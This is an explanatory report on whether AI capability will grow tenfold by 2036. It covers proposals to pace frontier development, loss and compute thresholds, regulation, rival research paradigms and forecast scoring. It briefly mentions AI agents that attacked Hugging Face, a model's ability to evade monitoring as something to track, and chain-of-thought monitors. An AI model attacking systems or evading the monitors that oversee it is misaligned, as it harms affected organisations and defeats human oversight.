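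OpenAI now monitors more of its training automatically, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. Even if everything the company does needed that much more, the delay would be less than two months, because OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold each year.

OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Some of the suspended work was on Astra, which could nevertheless finish week-long tasks by October. So far, the pause has not visibly changed METR's trend.

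OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants such slowdowns to become common until developers share safety standards. In September he wrote that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

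### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Now he believes that "even an extra year or two" of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

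The essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators a place inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve AI, and control the pace of the most advanced development more generally. He still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

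A proposed speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

As a rough calculation, suppose each generation of models takes three months and depends entirely on help from the one before. A 14-day wait then makes each generation about 15% longer, so a tenfold gain in time horizon takes about 14 months instead of 12. A 90-day wait doubles the length of each generation, so the same gain takes about two years. The real delays would be smaller, because human researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

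In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Voluntary limits complicate forecasting because a company can drop one when it becomes expensive.

### Common limits based on pretraining loss

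Under Pachocki's proposal of 22 November, developers would agree on a training limit based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. They would then set the next limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of misbehaviour.

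Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. If the figures use natural logarithms, a model in that range typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%. At the pace that Cotra and Denain found for 2026, OpenAI's models would pass through the range in about seven weeks, so developers would have little time to negotiate a limit once a model reached it.

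Loss has a clear advantage over training compute as the basis for a limit, because a company that finds a more efficient algorithm still has to stop at the same loss, even though it gets there with less compute. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who considers loss a much better guide than compute alone for this reason. Pachocki adds that loss works as a measure no matter how much of the development AI has automated.

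Comparing different companies' models is harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models compress a text equally well but one divides it into 30% more tokens, that model's loss per token is 23% lower, so it appears closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would remove that difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent body could fairly easily test every company on the same text.

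### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December. He supports shared measures and calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes.

For a tenfold forecast, the most important weakness of a loss limit is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, against 149 for o3. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The index rises about five points with each doubling of time horizon, so the 12-point gap corresponds to a time horizon roughly five times as long for o3.

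Kaplan also thinks companies could evade the limit at almost no cost, by changing their training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but might struggle to decide whether a subtler change was an evasion or an ordinary improvement.

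A limit on pretraining alone would also have the drawback of encouraging companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica writes that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

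Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period. They would close the largest gap in a loss limit. However, measuring overall ability depends on benchmarks, which soon become too easy for models, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to measure how much AI speeds up research.

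Larsen and colleagues also worry that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems without breaking the loss limit. They still support Pachocki's proposal as a first standard that developers could extend.

### Why a compute threshold leaks

Laws have mostly set their thresholds by training compute, which is easier to define than ability. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 FLOP.

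A fixed limit on training compute permits more capable models as algorithms improve. If a government bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, efficiency increases tenfold in log(10)/log(6) ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The largest permitted run can then produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 10^27 FLOP when the ban began.

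*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of efficiency gains ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold gain takes between seven months and just over two years.

To keep the best permitted model from improving, the government would have to lower the threshold as fast as efficiency rose. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the 10^26 FLOP limit would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP after five years. A single H100 chip could complete a run of that size in about a year. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

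Many of Anthropic's 2026 models took far less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心. Several of the year's most capable models may therefore fall below California's regulatory threshold, depending on how regulators count the compute.

Reasoning models also weaken thresholds because they can become more capable by working longer on each answer, which uses no training compute. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this shift could undermine laws built around the scale of pretraining.

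### Courts and governments

No court or government has yet imposed a general limit on AI progress. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. It was still pending in early December.

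Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Restricting a model's sale in Europe would reduce the reward for building it, but would not directly stop a company from training it elsewhere.

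Talks between the United States and China have produced no binding limit on AI. In September the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. The US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this.

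### How strict a slowdown would have to be

Even a long pause could still allow a tenfold gain if fast progress resumed afterwards. If all progress stopped for three years and then resumed at the latest pace, the time horizon would be ten times as long after four years. The next table shows the longest complete stop that still allows a tenfold gain within ten years.

| Doubling time after the stop | Time per tenfold gain | Longest stop |
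|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 9 years |
| 7 months | 23 months | 8 years |
| 12 months | 40 months | 6.7 years |
| 24 months | 80 months | 3.4 years |
| 36 months | 10 years | none |

A steady slowdown would have to be just as drastic, holding AI development below a tenth of its latest pace for the whole decade.

A real pause would probably delay progress by less than its own length. If developers may not train larger models but may continue their research, they accumulate unused methods. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and warn of rapid catch-up growth when a limit ends or a company breaks it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, two years of research under a cap would make the next full-size training run worth 36 times as much compute. By the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues measured, the resulting model's time horizon would be about five times as long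 as before. After three years it would be 11 times as long, so a single training run could deliver the whole tenfold gain.

A lasting cap on ability would rule out a tenfold gain if it stayed below ten times the present level. On METR's measure, that would mean no model could complete ten-week tasks with a 50% success rate. A lasting cap on training compute would be weaker. Even with compute frozen, algorithms that improved by 67% a year would bring a tenfold rise in time horizon by 2036. If algorithmic efficiency rose 1.9-fold a year, the rate Patel and Han found, the compute cap would have to fall by about 12% a year to prevent that rise. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the cap would have to fall by more than two-thirds each year. Algorithms might well improve more slowly under a cap, because some of the best methods help mainly in large training runs.

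Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could regularly interview the relatively few researchers who can advance the leading models. Such checks would achieve much less once AI could do the research itself. A cap also works best if it starts before anyone trains the model it is meant to prevent. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and no government could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

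## Whether the next advance will come from a different technology

Technical limits, as well as a cap, could stop progress in large language models. People often reply that another technology would then supply the tenfold gain, as new technologies have replaced old ones before. The replacement could come from another company or country, from another field such as chip design or neuroscience, or from another method within AI.

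### Another company, another field or another method

A change in which company leads is the most likely of these changes and matters least for the forecast. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later. With several companies competing, progress can continue when one of them makes mistakes, but competition doesn't protect against a limit in the technology they all use.

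New hardware could raise the limit on computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions neuromorphic chips, whose parts exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do, and analog computing, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Both might save a great deal of energy. If a new chip did ten times as much work per watt, a developer limited by its electricity supply would get ten times the computing power, but by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that would make time horizon only about 2.8 times as long. Ordinary chips are also improving, so a new kind of chip would have to outperform the ordinary chips available by the time it is ready.

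Neuroscience has mostly given AI starting points. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found an arrangement of cells in the visual cortex of cats. Fukushima later copied it in a forerunner of the convolutional network, and AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the ImageNet competition in 2012. A discovery about the brain in 2027 could easily take until after 2036 to improve AI.

The remaining possibility is a different method within AI, which is what most people who make the argument have in mind. Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of current methods, such as giving a model a longer memory, from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new type of network. They think evolutions have large research communities and are fairly easy to see coming, but that paradigm shifts are almost impossible to predict.

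### Successive S-shaped curves

The general argument starts from a common pattern. A technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a limit, so its performance over time looks like a stretched S. The usual formula is

performance = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the technology improves and m is the date at which it reaches half its ceiling. Long before m, performance grows almost exponentially. Long after m, it hardly grows at all.

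Overall performance can keep rising exponentially even though each technology levels off, if a new one with a higher ceiling takes over each time. For example, if a successor arrives every six years with a ceiling ten times as high, performance rises by 47% a year on average.

Computing is the standard example of progress that continued through several changes of technology. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), traced the price of calculation through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, or about 58-fold per decade.

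In other fields, mature technologies have gone without a successor. Feigenbaum and McCorduck described tenfold steps in travel, from walking to cars to jets. The next step would be an airliner that flies at 4,000 miles an hour. Concorde reached about a third of that speed, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and had no replacement. Airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Anyone who forecast travel speeds in 1960 by drawing successive S-curves would have been badly wrong, and the curves would not have shown why, because the formula describes only how one technology matures, not when or whether the next will arrive.

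A forecast for AI therefore needs a reason to expect a particular successor. Three well-known researchers have offered one.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who trained the 1989 postcode reader, left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs in Paris. The company reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). LeCun thinks language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, because they handle sequences of symbols and do not understand the physical world.

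He often supports this by comparing the data a child takes in through sight with the data used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry roughly one byte a second each, so the child has received about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each has received slightly less, 9 × 10^13 bytes. The comparison is not very strong, because successive moments of vision are highly repetitive and children who are born blind learn to reason and talk with none of this data.

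The technical argument is better. Most of what a camera records is unpredictable in detail, so a model that has to predict every pixel of a tree in the wind uses its capacity to predict how the leaves move. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) gives this as the reason for building world models that ignore unpredictable details and predict an abstract summary of the scene. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

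Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper with LeCun among its authors, describe a simple version. An encoder turns each video frame into a list of numbers, z. A predictor takes the current z and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and outputs a guess, ẑ, at the next z. Training minimises

(squared distance between ẑ and the real next z) + λ × (penalty for a poor spread of z values).

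Without the penalty, the encoder could make every prediction correct by turning every frame into the same numbers, which would carry no information about the frames. This failure is called collapse. The penalty measures how far the z values depart from a bell-shaped spread in every direction, and λ, here 0.1, sets its weight.

To act, the system encodes a picture of the goal. It then tests many random sequences of actions in the predictor, keeps those that end closest to the goal, varies them and repeats the process. After a few real movements, it observes the scene again and makes a new plan.

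LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large pretrained vision model, and its results were competitive. Its tasks were small and simulated, such as pushing a block into position or moving between two rooms. V-JEPA 2-AC, a larger system from Meta, takes about 16 seconds to plan an action, while planning with generated pixels takes about four minutes, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

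The approach also works on real robots. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), an arm controlled by a planner of this kind attempted five tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button, 20 times each. It succeeded in 94 of 100 attempts when given typed instructions. When given a picture of the goal instead, it succeeded in 85, compared with 60 for a baseline trained on the same data. It also completed 11 of 15 chains of four instructions (73%), close to the 78% expected if each step independently had a 94% chance of success.

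Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, tested a different claimed advantage, that JEPAs learn more efficiently. They measured how closely a text model and a vision model agree on which items are similar. On the same collection of web captions, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many training samples as a JEPA to reach the same level of agreement. A JEPA with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on this measure, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters.

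These gains in planning speed and data are well over tenfold on ratio scales. So far they have led to simple movements and a better match between text and pictures, much like the Fifth Generation's gains in inferences per second, which also did little for broader capability. Balestriero and LeCun also compare two embeddings directly, so their theory doesn't cover the kind of world model a robot needs, which predicts the result of an action.

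AMI is keeping any products it has secret. One of its vice-presidents said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even the partners and suppliers of world model companies sometimes don't know exactly what the companies are working on.

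Some developers of world models expect to keep using current methods. In September, World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li of ImageNet co-founded, announced Atlas, a model that generates and reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a type of transformer whose performance improves with training compute. If Atlas proved to be the next big advance, it would be as much a new use of existing technology as a new technology.

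### Sutton's learning from experience

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that search and learning, which are general methods that can use growing computing power, eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Developers of language models often cite the essay in favour of larger training runs. But Sutton thinks language models also rely on built-in human knowledge, in the form of human text, and he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they are a dead end.

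He thinks the missing piece is an agent that has goals and keeps learning from the results of its own actions. A language model's parameters stop changing when training ends. The model can take notes during a job, but a year of work at a company does not change the model itself the way it would change an employee.

One of Sutton's main contributions, temporal-difference learning, shows what learning during a task looks like. The agent keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation, and after each step it adjusts the estimate:

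V(before) ← V(before) + α × (reward + V(after) − V(before)).

The constant α sets the size of the adjustment. A driver who expects a 30-minute trip and meets heavy traffic after ten minutes may now expect another 25, for a total of 35. The driver can correct the original estimate by part of that five-minute error before arriving.

Reinforcement learning has worked very well in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. But games have exact rules and a clear score, which most real-world tasks lack. Sutton and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that standard neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn when training never stops. In one series of image tasks, accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% by the two-thousandth. Continually resetting a few little-used parts of the network largely prevented the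 loss. This is solid evidence that the problem is real and at least partly solvable, but it is a long way from an agent that learns general skills by acting in the world. Sutton has published plans and components for such an agent.

Genewein and colleagues accept much of the criticism of brute force. They point out that adding computing power to search without improving it in any other way fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly.

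### Sutskever's better generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three builders, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) recounts a November 2025 interview in which he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks that more data and computing power will still help but are unlikely to repeat the leaps of the past decade, and that AI is therefore returning to an age of research.

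Sutskever's main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but is worse at ordinary programming work than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours. He adds that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. His diagnosis fits tests by METR and Epoch AI, in which models did much better on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that require judgement. He estimated that AI that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, which means between 2030 and 2045 and puts 2036 well inside the range.

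He has not said publicly how he would fix the problem. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reports that SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026. *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the company gained access to those chips in July. But SSI published no research in its first two years. In late August, an SSI investor praised an unnamed new model as the year's most important release. 机器之心 took this to be SSI's first model, and Globes expected a language model. The investor has a financial stake in SSI, and praise from someone with early access is weaker evidence than a test result.

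### What other researchers think

Many researchers doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research, and 76% thought this outcome was unlikely or very unlikely.

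That large majority was answering a different question, since AI could become ten times more capable on many measures without reaching AGI. AAAI also published the result in March 2025, when reasoning models were six months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether these counted as a current approach. Genewein and colleagues, who work at a company that builds language models, also report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods are not enough for AGI. They expect evolutions of these methods to supply at least some of the missing parts. The disagreement is about whether developers can add the missing parts to language models or have to start again.

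### What language models have absorbed

So far, advances have come more often from adding to language models than from replacing them. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's confidence in reasoning models to mid-2023, when an internal project called RLSlow showed that training could get pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. This did not require replacing the language model, and developers have since added tools, document retrieval and computer control in the same way. Reinforcement learning, the core of Sutton's programme, now makes up a large part of the training.

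Language models have also done things that critics had said they could not. In January 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. ChatGPT could answer such questions within a year. For years, critics often cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as evidence that scaling had failed. GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles, but a version of the reasoning model o3 solved 88% in December 2024, at very high cost.

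LeCun also argued that long answers were bound to fail. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. Even if e is 0.01%, a million-token answer has only about a 4 × 10^(−44) chance of being right. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion holds only if no mistake is ever repaired. Models now correct many of their own errors, which is how they can finish tasks that take a person a week. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical results that would have seemed even less likely in 2022, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time.

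None of this refutes the three researchers' broader claims. Proofs and programs are the kinds of work where a checker can reward success, and a language model that can describe a table being pushed may still control a robot arm badly. No leading model learns from a year on the job as a person does. But the record does weaken the case for concluding that a task needs another technology because language models seem unable to do it.

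### How often major shifts arrive

The gaps between past technology shifts give one estimate of the chance of another within a decade. If the major shifts were AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, the gaps are five and seven years, an average of six. If shifts arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of none in ten years is e^(−10/6) ≈ 0.19, so the chance of at least one is about 81%.

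The figure depends on only two gaps, so the true average gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 50 years, which puts the chance between 18% and 99%. That range accounts only for sampling error, and not for the larger problem that people choose the list of inventions already knowing which ones mattered.

LeCun, by contrast, told Le Monde in January 2026 that AI had had two revolutions, deep learning twelve years earlier and chatbots three years earlier, according to *From language models to world models*, an article by the French data protection authority, CNIL. His own company is meant to bring about the third. The first two are nine years apart, and his list leaves out both the Transformer and reasoning models.

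A shift to a different technology also has to be large enough and come early enough to produce a tenfold gain within the decade. For example, most of the tenfold improvement in the ImageNet contest came in the years after AlexNet won. The next table varies these assumptions.

| Assumption | Average gap | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts in 2012, 2017 and 2024 | 6 years | 81% |
| LeCun's two revolutions | 9 years | 67% |
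| Half of the three shifts' successors bring a tenfold gain | 12 years | 57% |
| Half do, and each needs four years to mature | 12 years | 39% |
| Only three shifts since AI research began in 1956 | 23 years | 35% |

The last row is probably too harsh, since it ignores every advance before 2012. But starting the count in 2012, the year of a success, makes shifts look more frequent than they are.

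### How rarely one invention causes a sudden jump

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace described how AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. Only ten events clearly produced a jump of 100 years or more on some measure. They include the steamship Great Eastern, the first nuclear weapons and the discovery of new superconductors in 1987.

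Ten is a generous count, because AI Impacts looked especially at cases where people had suggested a jump. Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but not clearly ahead in energy per dollar. AI Impacts did not find even a ten-year jump from AlexNet. The winning error fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, compared with 2.4 the year before, so AlexNet made about four years of progress in one.

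This is good evidence that a single invention is unlikely to revive a stalled trend overnight. It is weaker evidence against a tenfold gain over ten years, which doesn't require a sudden jump. But a new method usually starts out worse than the mature one it replaces, as neural networks did on photographs, and it has to catch up before it adds anything. If language models stalled in 2031, a successor would have five years to catch up with them and then surpass them.

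### What the possibility adds

*Pathways to short TAI timelines*, by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, describes seven ways in which AI could transform society by 2035, two of which depend on a new approach. The organisation argues that the existence of so many routes should raise confidence that one of them will work.

In principle, the possibility of another technology raises the chance of a tenfold gain. If language models deliver the gain with probability p, and something else does so with probability q when they fail, the total is p + (1 − p)q. If q is 40%, the total is 70% when p is 50%, but 97% when p is 95%. On METR's measure, language models need only about one more year at the latest pace to achieve a tenfold gain, so another technology would be decisive only if they stalled almost immediately. It matters more for physical work, where language models are weaker.

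Different routes to the same goal often fail together. World models run on the same kinds of chip as language models, so an electricity shortage or a collapse in investment would hurt both. Disappointment with one kind of AI has also reduced funding for others, as in the late 1980s, when companies lost faith in rule-based expert systems. Genewein and colleagues suggest the opposite could happen, with researchers pursuing new paradigms harder if scaling hit a ceiling. That is plausible given the several billion dollars already invested in AMI and SSI, as long as the funding lasts until progress resumes.

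Forecasters also cannot check a prediction before 2036 if it specifies neither the advance nor its date. LeCun's approach at least allows a more specific claim. The robot arm completed 73% of its four-instruction chains, which implies a failure rate of about 7.5% per instruction. Researchers could test every year for a tenfold gain, which would mean completing forty-instruction chains at the same success rate. That would require the arm to fail at only about 0.8% of instructions.

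## How such forecasts are judged, and how they have scored

Most forecasts about AI in 2036 are harder to check than a count of the instructions a robot arm can follow. The AI forecasts that can already be checked mostly underestimated test scores and company revenue, and often overestimated how quickly AI would replace workers. Most of them covered only a few years, so they are weak evidence about a decade.

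### What a checkable forecast needs

The forecast "AI will be ten times better in ten years" can hardly turn out wrong, because the forecaster can choose the measure afterwards. A scorable forecast needs a measure, a threshold, a date, a probability and someone to judge the outcome. Masayoshi Son's forecasts have dates and multiples, but no measure to apply the multiples to.

A checkable version of the forecast might be: "There is a 90% chance that, by 5 December 2036, METR will have reported a 50% time horizon of at least 400 hours for a model on public sale." The 90% is only an example. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about one 40-hour work week in October 2026, so 400 hours would be a tenfold gain. A first check is possible at the end of 2031, when the time horizon would be about 126 hours if it grew by 26% a year, the rate needed for a tenfold gain in ten years.

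The judge is the hardest part of a forecast to fix ten years in advance. METR could close or stop measuring time horizons. Cotra doubts that time horizons will stay meaningful for tasks that take several weeks, because people can usually divide such work among a team. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would take instead. A careful forecaster would name a backup measure and judge now.

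Smaller changes can also spoil a question. One 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people of harmful things. OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its list of risks, so the question had no answer, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

When a panel judges the outcome, forecasters are predicting how the panel will vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public, asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert answered 23%. The institute's report first gave this figure as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*. The difference matters because an expert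 who thinks rapid progress very unlikely could still expect a quarter of the panel to vote for it.

### The Brier score

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not.

A single result shows little, because even a perfect forecaster's 90% forecasts should fail one time in ten. Suppose two people answer the same ten questions, and seven of the events happen. Each forecast is scored by its squared error, so lower is better. The person who gave 90% every time has an average score of (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, and the one who gave 70% has (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Answering 50% every time would also score 0.25, the same as the 90% forecaster. Forecasters can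 expect their best score if they give the probability they believe.

ForecastBench is an ongoing test made up mostly of short-range questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, averaged 0.081 on it in October 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that the test's organisers have since converted the scores to a percentage, on which answering 50% to every question earns 50% and perfect foresight earns 100%.

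*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, but researchers don't yet know how far that skill extends to other kinds of questions. No AI forecaster has existed long enough to have a record on ten-year questions.

### Extending a trend: 53 technologies

The simplest way to forecast a technology is to assume that its past trend will continue. Farmer and Lafond tested this method in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

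They treated progress as a random walk with drift:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise.

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ, the drift, is its average yearly change, and K is the typical size of the noise. Each year's step starts from wherever the last one ended, so one bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. If costs tended to return to a fixed trend line, the effect of a bad year would soon fade.

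To forecast τ years ahead, one adds τ times the average past change to the current value. If the average comes from m yearly changes, the typical error is about

K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from noise that accumulates each year. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the drift from a limited record, because any error in that estimate repeats in every year of the forecast. When the drift is estimated from five years of changes, the typical forecast error is five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead.

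Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data available at each date. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The extra error fits a pattern in which good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the noise cancels out more slowly. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Further out, progress was slightly slower than the trend.

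A tenfold gain in a decade means a dollar buys 26% more each year, or the same amount costs about 21% less each year. Only five of the 53 technologies (9%) improved that fast on average.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Gain over ten years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | about 4,400 times |
| Hard disks | 44% | 330 times |
| Transistors | 39% | 150 times |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 90 times |
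| Laser diodes | 30% | 37 times |
| Solar panels, for comparison | 10% | 2.7 times |

Knowing only that AI is an improving technology, one would therefore give a tenfold gain about one chance in ten. That is far too low for AI, because four of the five fast technologies are electronic hardware, which AI runs on, and several of AI's own measures have lately grown faster than anything in the table. None of the chemicals, foods or household goods improved nearly as fast.

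### A ten-year forecast with its error range

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels, which cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Their data covered 33 yearly changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. Ten years of drift lowers the logarithm of the cost by 1.0, so the central forecast for 2023 is $0.82 × e^(−1), or about 30 cents per watt.

The formula gives a typical error of 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33) ≈ 0.54. Allowing for runs of good and bad years, as Farmer and Lafond do, raises it to 0.73. The 95% range extends two typical errors either side of the forecast, from 7 cents to $1.29, so even with 33 years of data the highest price is 18 times the lowest. The method gives about a 4% chance of a tenfold fall in price and about a 9% chance that panels would cost more in 2023 than in 2013.

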